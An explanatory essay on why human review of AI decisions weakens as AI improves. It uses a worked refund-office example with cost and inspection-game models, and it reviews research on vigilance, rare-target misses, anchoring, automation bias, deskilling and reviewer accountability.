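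*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same radiologists' answers on 15 findings instead of the two broad ones in the main study. Their accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also tended to gain more. These are correlations, so they don't show that training people to judge their own accuracy would make the AI more useful to them.

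Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the original radiology study, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). That would suit tasks in which AI and people are each clearly better at certain cases, but an office would still have to decide how serious an error must be to justify a human check.

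### What one review is worth

To answer that, the office can add up what a careful check gains and loses. The check catches an AI error with probability $p \times q$, the AI error rate times the catch rate, and each catch saves the loss $L$. With probability $(1-p) \times w$, the reviewer overturns a decision that was correct, which costs $H$. The check itself costs $c$. Its value to the office is therefore

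$$V = p\,q\,L - (1-p)\,w\,H - c.$$

In the refund office, $q$ is 0.8 and $c$ is €1.50, which equals three minutes' pay at €30 an hour. Suppose the reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions and each wrong override costs €200.

| AI error rate | Loss per AI error | Saved by catches | Lost to wrong overrides | Cost of checking | Value per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €200 | €3.20 | €1.96 | €1.50 | −€0.26 |
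| 0.2% | €200 | €0.32 | €2.00 | €1.50 | −€3.18 |
| 0.2% | €20,000 | €32.00 | €2.00 | €1.50 | +€28.50 |

If every AI error cost €200, careful review would lose money even before the upgrade, when the error rate was 2%. Review would gain €1.70 per claim if the reviewer never overrode a correct decision, but overriding 1% of them is enough to turn that gain into a loss. After the upgrade, checking all 1,000 claims would catch 1.6 errors a day and overturn about 10 correct decisions, so roughly six out of seven of her overrides would be wrong.

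Review can make decisions less accurate even if it costs nothing. When $L$ and $H$ are equal and $c$ is zero, it helps only if $p$ is greater than $w/(q+w)$, which is about 1.2% in this office. The recruiters who worked with the 85% AI caught about half of its errors and overturned about 22% of its correct recommendations. At those rates, their review would improve the result only if the AI were wrong more than 29% of the time.

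The last row of the table describes claims on which any AI error would cost €20,000. Review is clearly worth it there, even though the AI is wrong only once in 500 claims. Most queues mix such claims with ordinary ones. If one AI error in a hundred is severe and the others are ordinary, the average error costs €398. Checking every claim then gains €2.91 per claim at the 2% error rate and loses €2.86 at the 0.2% rate. After the upgrade, it is still worth checking the claims on which an error would be severe, but not every claim.

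Suppose all the severe errors occur among the 20 claims a day that involve heaters and similar products. After the upgrade, the system makes one severe error every 50 days, or one per 1,000 of these claims. Carefully checking each one is worth about €12.50, and checking all 20 takes an hour. The office could openly stop reviewing the other 980 claims and still prevent most of the severe losses, if it knows where they occur.

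In the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues made a similar calculation, setting the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varying the cost of a missed finding. If each missed case of airspace opacity (cloudiness in the lungs) costs less than about $100, the best policy leaves almost every decision to the AI. When a miss is expensive enough, the best policy involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without showing her the AI's prediction.

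An office has to estimate $q$ and $w$ under its reviewers' actual working conditions. People may catch fewer errors once they have seen the AI's answer. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports on a study with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI gave a false all-clear. In such cases, radiologists without AI had a sensitivity 32% higher than those who used it, meaning they found more of the cancers present. An office that measured $q$ by giving its reviewers files without the AI's decision might therefore expect too much of them.

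### How unchecked work hides errors

The most uncertain number in the formula is usually $p$, because the office learns about errors mainly by checking. Suppose the AI error rate is 2% and the refund office checks every claim carefully. The staff find 16 errors a day, so the manager sees a reported error rate of 1.6%. The office then cuts the careful checks to 5% of claims, or 50 a day. The staff now find 0.8 errors a day on average, and on about 45% of days they find none. The reported error rate drops to 0.08%, although the AI has not changed, and more than 19 wrong decisions now go out every day instead of 4.

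The manager might take the lower figure as proof that she was right to cut the checks. If one error in a hundred is severe, checking every claim is really worth €2.91 per claim. But if she puts 0.08% into the formula, checking seems to lose €3.24 per claim. She might reasonably cut the checks again, and the reported error rate would then fall further.

The manager can correct the error rate if she knows that the reviewer carefully checked only 50 claims and that they were a random sample. She divides the 0.8 errors by 50 instead of 1,000, which gives 1.6%, and then divides by the catch rate to get the true rate of 2%. But when a reviewer signs all 1,000 claims and reads only 50, the records list 1,000 reviews and almost no errors, so nominal review produces the same figures as an excellent AI.

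Complaints reveal some of the AI's errors, but they are a skewed sample. A customer who receives no refund for her coffee machine may well write again. One who receives a refund he wasn't entitled to will probably keep quiet. If the AI treats a smoking heater as a routine return, the customer has his money and no reason to write. If most of the AI's errors are overpayments, the office could lose money for months without receiving a complaint.

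Hospital records have the same ambiguity. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have looked less closely at what it flagged. Patient mortality did not change while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which is evidence against severe harm. But mortality depends on many things and would probably not reveal a modest rise in missed or needless diagnoses.

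The fact-checking results suggest letting the AI decide wherever it is confident. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring recommends considering this so that people can concentrate on harder cases. It works only as long as the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy as well as it did when last tested. In the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had the true answer for every statement and could adjust the AI's probabilities to match. They note that a company could readjust them when the cases slowly change, but it would need recent cases for which it knows both the AI's estimate and the truth. An office that never checks the confident decisions stops collecting the data it needs to detect when they go wrong.

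### Changed conditions and repeated mistakes

An error rate describes the cases it was measured on. Suppose a chain of shops starts printing its receipts in a new layout after the upgrade. The chain accounts for 100 of the office's 1,000 daily claims, and the AI misreads the purchase date on 15 of them. The overall error rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.7%. If the office checks 50 claims a day at random, about five will come from this chain, and the staff will probably catch the first misread date within two or three days. If it checks only the claims the AI marks as uncertain, and the AI reports high confidence in the wrong dates, the staff will find none of them.

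The cost of an error can also change while the error rate stays the same. In January, missing a report of a hot power adapter may cost the office €30. In March, after the manufacturer has traced several fires to that model, missing the same report could cost thousands. An office that stopped reviewing these claims in January made a sensible choice, but someone now needs to notice that the reason for it no longer applies.

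The formula also treats errors as separate events. That is reasonable for a tired clerk, who might misread one date and get the next one right, but a flaw in an AI system can affect every claim that fits a certain pattern. Catching the first error is then worth much more than €200, because it can lead the office to correct the flaw and prevent the later errors.

After the upgrade, if only ordinary errors occur, a daily sample of 50 careful checks loses about €159 a day, or almost €40,000 over 250 working days. Suppose that a faulty rule adds two wrong refusals a day. If nobody notices for a year, 500 customers lose their refunds and the office loses €100,000. With the sample, each wrong refusal has a 5% chance of being checked and, if checked, an 80% chance of being detected. On average, 25 customers are wrongly refused before a reviewer catches the first case, at a cost of €5,000. If the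 office then repairs the rule, the sample has saved €95,000. One such fault a year would pay for the checks more than twice over, even though almost every check on its own would lose money.

This holds only if the 80% catch rate applies to the repeated error. If reviewers can't recognise the mistake, they will miss it every time. The customer with the broken camera shows how this could happen. If the AI consistently misinterprets a certain diagnostic log, and nobody in the office can read the log, even a careful check of all 1,000 claims would leave the error in place, and the reported error rate would not include it.

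## How attention and skill decline when the AI is usually right

The economic models explain why a reviewer might choose to save effort. But a reviewer who wants to catch every error can still miss many. Her attention may fade during a long shift, and she may overlook errors because she rarely sees one. Reading the AI's answer first can bias her own judgement towards it. Over months or years, she may also lose the skill that checking requires.

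### Attention during a long shift

People get worse at detecting what they are watching for during a long period of monitoring, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, which they missed more often after the first half hour. Researchers have since observed similar declines in people who monitor computer networks for intruders, operate partly automated trains or supervise industrial plants.

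Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America studied people who share monitoring with a machine. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute period, 16 faults appeared on the gauges. The system corrected some, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others.

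For one group, the system's reliability stayed constant, with the system catching 14 of the 16 faults in every period for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ measurably in the first period, but after that the alternating group caught clearly more of the faults the system missed. Their detection rate for these faults passed 80% after the fourth period, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the system off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

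This experiment doesn't show that people pay less attention to a more reliable machine. In the constant group, participants whose system caught 14 faults did about as well as those whose system caught 9. Whether the reliability changed mattered more. But the experiment had only 24 people across four schedules, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both reliability levels were also far below the 98% or 99.8% accuracy of the AI in the refund office. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem between 99% and 100%, but didn't test this.

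Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report similar results with 40 people. Participants using the system whose reliability stayed constant did substantially worse after about 20 minutes. But when participants only had to monitor the gauges, they caught the faults the system missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The lapses therefore seem to come more from competing tasks than from tiredness. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. A refund reviewer who also answers the phone is in a similar position. One who only reviews claims might do better, but the sessions lasted half an hour and cannot show how she would do after six hours.

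Evidence about current AI is much weaker on this point. Anthropic observed approval fatigue among Claude Code users, which fits the pattern but doesn't show whether they missed dangerous commands more often late in a session.

### Errors that are too rare to expect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people miss things more often simply because they are rare. Untrained participants searched for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. According to Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), this setup let the researchers collect 2,000 trials in which 2% of the images contained a tool, and a few hundred in which half did. Participants missed a significantly larger share of the tools when tools were rare, and they raised fewer false alarms. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled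 when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Participants could look at each image for as long as they wanted, which they could not do with Parasuraman's gauges. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises later work showing that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

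Wolfe and his colleagues then tested radiologists with 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer. The radiologists read them as a separate set. Over many months, the researchers also slipped the same cases into the hospital's ordinary work, where cancer is very rare. There, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the rate in the separate set. The researchers had chosen fairly subtle cancers, but Wolfe notes that estimates put the miss rate in ordinary screening at 20% to 30%. He suggests that the rarity of cancer might account for perhaps half of the errors in screening.

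Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence for something they rarely see, which psychologists call a criterion shift. A standard model from signal detection theory shows what this could do to a refund reviewer. Suppose that each file gives her an impression of how suspicious the AI's decision is, expressed as a number $x$. For correct decisions, $x$ is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong ones it is distributed in the same way around $d$. She overrides the AI when $x$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If $L$ is the loss from a missed error and $H$ the cost of a wrong override, her best threshold is

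$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{H}{L}\right).$$

The threshold rises as the AI error rate $p$ falls. Suppose $d$ is 3 and the reviewer considers a missed error seven times as bad as a wrong override.

| AI error rate | Threshold | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.15 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 2.92 | 53% | 0.2% |

After the upgrade, she catches barely half of the errors in the files she reads, although she reads them just as carefully. Her higher threshold for overriding the AI is sensible for ordinary claims. If she could read all 1,000 files, it would let through about one more error every two days but prevent about 14 wrong overrides a day. It is too high for a report of a smoking heater, where a miss does far more than seven times as much harm as a wrong override. She would need a much lower threshold for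 those claims, but she may not apply one after forming her habits on thousands of routine files.

In this model, the catch rate $q$ falls as $p$ falls, whereas the refund office calculations so far have held $q$ at 80%. A manager who measured $q$ before an upgrade could therefore overestimate it afterwards.

These experiments varied how often weapons or tumours appeared, not how often an AI made mistakes. The effect may also be weaker in an office, because comparing a date in an email with a deadline has fixed steps and so leaves less room for stopping early than searching a picture does. The mammogram study that Hall described is closer to reviewing an AI's work, but the AI gave a false all-clear in almost a quarter of the study's cases, so we can learn little from it about reviewers who meet one such error in 500.

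### Judging after seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's decision before she opens the file may also be influenced by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. The participants then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. A relevant number from a system that is usually right should have at least as much influence as an irrelevant one.

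*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether it matters that the answer comes from an AI. The researchers gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teacher could work out the right mark. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where the student deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to an AI or a human colleague, then asked each teacher for her own mark.

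Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the right one. In the harsh version, the gap averaged 1.38 points when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, they estimate a difference of 0.30 points, which is the 22% they report. In the lenient version they found no measurable difference, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

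So teachers were more willing to leave a harsh mark unchanged when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. Wrongly refusing a refund is similar to marking too harshly, so refund reviewers might let wrong refusals through more readily than wrong payments, but the experiment didn't test decisions about money.

Even when the suggested mark was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' final marks were well over a point away from the mark they could read off a checklist. This looks like anchoring, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gap the suggestion caused, because no group graded the same work without one. It measures the additional effect of labelling the suggestion as AI.

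The reason for that additional effect is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of it to teachers seeing a harsh AI as capable. Yet the teachers rated the AI as less capable than a human colleague in both versions, and gave these ratings only after choosing their marks. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. She also warned that a single grading task leaves out the repeated use of real AI tools. The only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, so the experiment shows little about how teachers would grade when a student's record was at stake.

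The larger estimate of how often people accept wrong answers comes from three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 participants. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave them seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

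In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing one's own.

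The 80% figure covers only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the assistant. They did so about half the time, so they followed a wrong AI answer on roughly 42% of the puzzles for which the assistant would have given one. They would have gotten many of these puzzles wrong anyway, since people working alone got 46% right. Accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower, at 31.5%, when the available assistant was wrong, and rose to 71% when it was right. Participants with access to the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone, even though about half the AI's answers were wrong.

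Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as significant for anyone who manages people, but the participants differed from paid reviewers. They had no duty to check the assistant, no file of evidence to consult and no career at risk. The assistant's wrong answers were also the ones people find most tempting, while a real AI may make mistakes that look odd to a person. But a deployed AI is usually right far more often than this assistant was, which would give a reviewer more reason to trust it.

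An explanation can make people more likely to accept the AI's answer. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues studied 257 medical students who made 3,855 paid diagnostic decisions. Giving them the AI's reasons raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when its advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when its advice was wrong. The students apparently found the reasons about equally persuasive in both cases.

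People can also give AI too little weight, as Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists and, in a separate study, among fact-checkers. People can give AI too much weight in some cases and too little in others when they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues describe. The people who consulted Shaw and Nave's assistant rejected 7% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. Simply making them more suspicious would have led them to reject more of both.

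### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem for people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it well. That person must take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation, but their skill declines because they no longer practise the task.

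Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors can hide this problem because they learned the work by hand before the machine arrived. Their successors will not have had that chance. In the refund office, a reviewer who decided claims herself for ten years may know which shops print misleading receipts. Someone hired after the AI arrived has mostly seen finished decisions. She might sign just as many claims and look equally competent to her manager until the AI makes an unusual mistake.

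The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

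The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The doctors may have been busier in the second period, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas. The detection rate also doesn't show how many adenomas the doctors missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Shaw and Nave cite the study as reporting that repeated deference to AI can erode a doctor's unaided performance. This goes beyond the data, because Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how often the doctors deferred.

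Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than the skill. A doctor used to seeing a box drawn around each suspicious spot may search the screen less actively when the boxes are missing. She might recover within days of working without the AI, whereas a doctor who had forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need retraining. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

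Short breaks from manual work probably do little harm. In another experiment from their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants complete ten minutes of manual control, ten of automatic control and ten more of manual control, and repeat this sequence for a total of four rounds. Participants showed no measurable loss when they took over again. But the Polish doctors had used the AI for up to three months, and a refund reviewer may work with hers for years.

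A newer experiment tested whether using AI hinders people from acquiring skills in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Because the experiment was randomised, it is better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But it covers a single learning session and doesn't show what happens to people who are already experts.

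Losing skill also weakens the incentive to check. The detection rate in the Polish centres fell by about a fifth. If the refund reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, she would need about €1,190 per catch, instead of €937.50, to make checking worthwhile at the 0.2% error rate.

### What effort, expertise and training can change

Shaw and Nave tested whether motivation helps in their third experiment, with 450 people recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback. Among participants who consulted the AI, those with pay and feedback overrode 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling its right answers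 from its wrong ones.

| Accuracy | Without pay and feedback | With pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 42% | 64% |
| AI available and right | 69% | 81% |
| AI available and wrong | 31% | 46% |

Effort improved the answers in every row, but access to a wrong AI still lowered accuracy, by about 12 percentage points without the incentives and about 19 with them. The figures without AI come from only one puzzle per person, so the apparent increase may be due to chance. Shaw and Nave also changed pay and feedback together, so they can't say how much each contributed. A refund reviewer may not learn for weeks, if ever, that she signed a wrong decision.

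Tversky and Kahneman had already found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the influence of the wheel of fortune. Thinking harder helps most when people have an independent way to reach the answer. They can work out the price of the ball, but few know how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Similarly, a reviewer who can open the email and read the date has a way to check the AI's answer, but one who cannot read the diagnostic log has little else to rely on.

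Extra effort helps less when the problem is that targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling participants whether they had answered correctly. This also produced more false alarms, which suggests that it made people more willing to report a target at least as much as it improved their ability to spot one. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, but rarity still influenced them more than reward did.

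A determined reviewer can stay attentive for a while, particularly if she has no competing tasks. Bainbridge, drawing on the research that followed Mackworth, doubted that even a highly motivated person could watch a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Trying harder during a review does the least to make up for lost skill. A reviewer who has forgotten the deadline rules, or never learned them, can spend an hour on a claim and still get it wrong.

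Expertise offers limited protection. Wolfe's radiologists were professionals, and his group found similar effects in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners. The 2010 review of complacency and automation bias concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. An expert may still catch more errors than a novice, even if rarity and anchoring affect them equally, because she starts with a higher catch rate.

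Familiarity with technology may not help either. In the grading experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers who were younger, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It had no measurable effect on teachers who were older, had no postgraduate degree or lacked that confidence, though Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain. Shaw and Nave's participants resisted wrong answers better if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed demanding thinking, and worse if they trusted AI more.

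More specific training might work better than general warnings. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou's team is developing a course that shows teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong, because she thinks telling them that AI makes mistakes is not enough. Wolfe reports some evidence that bursts of practice with feedback help airport screeners, who face much the same problem as his laboratory participants. By 2016 he had not had the chance to try this practice with radiologists.

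## What reviewers do when they expect no one to check them

How carefully a reviewer works depends on her manager as well as on her training and motivation. If he never checks the claims she has signed, she loses nothing by signing them unread. But checking takes him time and effort, and he finds fewer mistakes as the AI improves.

### An inspection game in the refund office

In game theory, an inspection game has one player who can save effort by breaking a rule and another who can pay to find out whether the first player broke it. The invented example below adds the manager to the refund office. As before, a careful check costs the reviewer €1.50 and catches 80% of AI errors, and an ordinary error costs the company €200. For simplicity, the reviewer never overturns a correct decision, and everyone has enough time.

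The manager can re-check a signed claim for €3. He finds an error only if a careful check by the reviewer would have found it, and he finds it in time to save the company the €200. Each missed error he finds costs the reviewer €500, perhaps through a lost bonus and a poor appraisal.

If she signs a claim without reading it, the probability that it contains an error he could find is $p \times q$. He re-examines it with probability $a$, the audit rate. She therefore reads the file only if

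$$a \times p \times q \times 500 > 1.50.$$

At the 2% error rate, the left side is €8 times $a$, so she reads the files only if he audits more than 18.75% of her approvals.

The manager makes a similar calculation. If the reviewer reads nothing, re-checking a claim saves the company $p \times 0.8 \times 200$ on average, which is €3.20 at the 2% rate and only 20 cents more than the re-check costs. Once $p$ falls below 1.875%, a re-check saves less than the €3 it costs, so auditing loses money even if the manager is certain that she reads nothing. She can work this out too, so neither of them checks.

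Above 1.875%, neither of them can settle into a fixed habit. If she read every file, his re-checks would find nothing and he would stop. She would then stop reading, and re-checking would be worthwhile again. In the game's equilibrium, she reads and he re-checks unpredictably, each just often enough that the other does equally well whether or not they check.

| AI error rate | Saved by re-checking an unread approval | Audit rate at which reading pays her | Files she reads |
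|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €8.00 | 7.5% | 62.5% |
| 2% | €3.20 | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| 1% | €1.60 | 37.5% | none |
| 0.2% | €0.32 | over 100% | none |

At the 2% rate, the AI makes 20 errors a day. The reviewer catches one on average, the manager finds about three, and 16 reach the customers. If the AI improves slightly, to an error rate of 1.8%, the audits end and all 18 errors reach the customers, so the better AI leads to more wrong decisions.

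This trap depends on the manager deciding each day whether an audit is worthwhile. Suppose he instead announces that he will audit 26% of approvals for the whole year, and everyone believes him. At an error rate of 1.5%, that is enough to make the reviewer read every file. The audits cost 78 cents per claim, and her reading saves the company €2.40. But the audits would find no errors month after month, so anyone looking for savings would be tempted to cut them.

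After the upgrade to 0.2%, even a believable announcement wouldn't help. If he audited every approval, signing a claim unread would cost her an average of 80 cents, less than the €1.50 it costs to read it. To make reading worthwhile for her, he would have to raise the penalty per missed error to more than €937.50, or to more than €5,000 if he audited only 18.75% of approvals. Few employees would accept a job with a €5,000 penalty for overlooking one email.

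### When the manager has less to lose than the customer

A company that bears the whole loss from every error is right to skip checks that cost more than they save, so it isn't always a failure when neither the company nor the reviewer checks.

Failing to audit the reviewer is a mistake when the manager's stake in an error is smaller than the full loss it causes. Suppose all the AI's errors are wrongly refused refunds, and most of the customers give up without complaining. Each customer loses €200, but the company spends an average of only €20 per error on handling complaints. Auditing is then worth its cost to the manager only if the AI is wrong more than 18.75% of the time. At the 2% error rate, the manager never audits, so the reviewer never reads the cases, and customers lose €4,000 a day. Careful checks would have saved them €3,200 a day at a cost of €1,500.

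The same can happen with rare severe errors. After the upgrade, about one in 1,000 claims for heaters and similar products contains an error that causes a loss of €20,000. Re-checking a claim of this kind that the reviewer has not read costs €3 and prevents an average loss of €16. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, and the customer and her insurer the rest, the re-check saves the company only €1.60. That is less than the re-check costs, so the manager does not have it done.

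The manager's personal stake may be even smaller than the company's. His superiors might judge him by handling times, and he may have moved to another post by the time a neglected error causes trouble. He won't learn of the problem from his reports either, because they show a falling error count. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* cautions that requiring a human in the loop without rethinking pay and accountability can create an illusion of control. Such a company requires the reviewer's signature, but the manager has no reason to check whether the reviewer examined the decision.

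### Experiments with employees who expect no review

Unlike the reviewer in the game, who knows the audit rate, a real reviewer has to guess it from what her manager asks about and what has happened to her colleagues. If the manager audits 20% of her approvals but never mentions it, she may behave as if he audited none. The expectation that she will have to justify how she checked the AI's output is called monitoring accountability.

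Le and Kunz tested the effect of this expectation in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency whose client was a clothing shop. They read the shop's opening hours and delivery terms, then accepted or rejected four social media posts written by an AI. Two posts were correct. Of the other two, one wrongly listed the shop as open around the clock, and one advertised free shipping on all orders, when only orders above $50 qualified.

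Le and Kunz told one group to verify all the content thoroughly, submit it to a manager for review and justify their decisions. They told the other group that basic verification was enough and that the posts could go to the client without a manager's review. Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency. Each additional point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the incorrect post about opening hours by about 1.75 and the incorrect post about shipping by about 1.6. Complacency had no measurable effect on whether participants accepted the two correct posts.

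The second experiment repeated the design with 160 retail workers, using a summary of customer feedback that contained an invented compliment about colour options. The results were similar, and neither work experience nor effort in learning to use AI had a measurable effect on complacency. However, anyone could have found the mistake by comparing two short texts, with or without expertise in retail.

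A third experiment tested whether participants who felt less accountable simply trusted the AI more. They reviewed an email for a car dealer in which the AI had extended an online offer to customers in the showroom. Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent, but they did not believe more strongly in the AI's expertise. Le and Kunz conclude that accountability works through complacency and not through overreliance. Their evidence for this distinction is weak, because the difference between the two routes fell just short of statistical significance when they compared them directly.

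The other three experiments varied the working conditions. In one, which closely resembled the refund office, 279 participants checked an AI's report on a refund request. The AI had left out the customer's remark that the charger was missing. The experiment varied whether participants had long, detailed instructions and whether they had several other urgent jobs. Feeling less accountable was most strongly linked to complacency when the task was complicated and the workload was heavy. In each of the other three combinations, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. A reviewer with simple claims and a light workload might therefore keep reading even if nobody asks about her work, but the experiment was probably too small to settle that.

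In the next experiment, participants checked a clinic's appointment schedule from which the AI had dropped a doctor's break, working either alone or as part of a team. The more complacent team members were less willing to check AI output, but complacency made no measurable difference among people working alone. Le and Kunz suspect that people in a team expect someone else to catch the error. However, Le and Kunz also told team members that mistakes could disrupt the whole clinic, and told those working alone that mistakes would matter little, so the groups differed in the stakes as well as in whether they shared the work. The experiment measured how willing people said they were to check, which may differ from how much they would check.

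The manager's audits could create a similar problem. If a reviewer believes the manager will correct whatever she misses, an error she lets through will seem less likely to harm a customer. A reviewer who works mainly out of concern for customers might then take less care, while one who fears the €500 penalty would take more.

### How much of the effect comes from being checked

In a summary for a service research network, Kunz and Le call the lack of accountability for monitoring the main cause of complacency, arguing that people have no reason to double-check if nobody is watching. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of accountability, because the two groups also received different instructions about how thoroughly to verify. Participants who were told that basic verification was enough, and then read the posts quickly, were doing what the researchers had asked. To separate the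 two effects, the experiments needed one group told to verify thoroughly but not expecting a review, and another told to verify briefly but expecting one.

Le and Kunz assigned participants to the groups at random, but their regressions appear to use how accountable each person said she felt, not which group she was in. If so, the analysis loses the benefit of random assignment, because a conscientious person may both feel more accountable and read more carefully, whatever her instructions. The article doesn't report what share of each group accepted the wrong posts, which would have been the simplest test.

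The implied effects are also modest. In the first experiment, the two groups differed by only 0.44 points in how accountable they felt, because even people without a manager's review felt quite accountable. If 50% of the group with a manager's review had accepted the false opening hours, the estimated effect through complacency implies that about 52% of the group without one would have done so. In the car dealer experiment, the instructions changed people's sense of accountability much more, and the same calculation gives an increase from 50% to about 57%.

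These results don't fully support the claim that accountability is the primary driver. In the refund and clinic experiments, complacency was more strongly associated with overreliance than with a lack of accountability. In the last of the six experiments, the reverse was true. Le and Kunz acknowledge that people playing a role online cannot fully reproduce how professionals behave. Their participants also made only one or a few decisions, so the experiments don't show what happens to a reviewer who signs a thousand claims a day for a year and never hears about any of them.

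In an older experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong information. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation cross-checked it more and made fewer errors. If the researchers had compared pilots only by how accountable they felt, making them accountable would have seemed to work.

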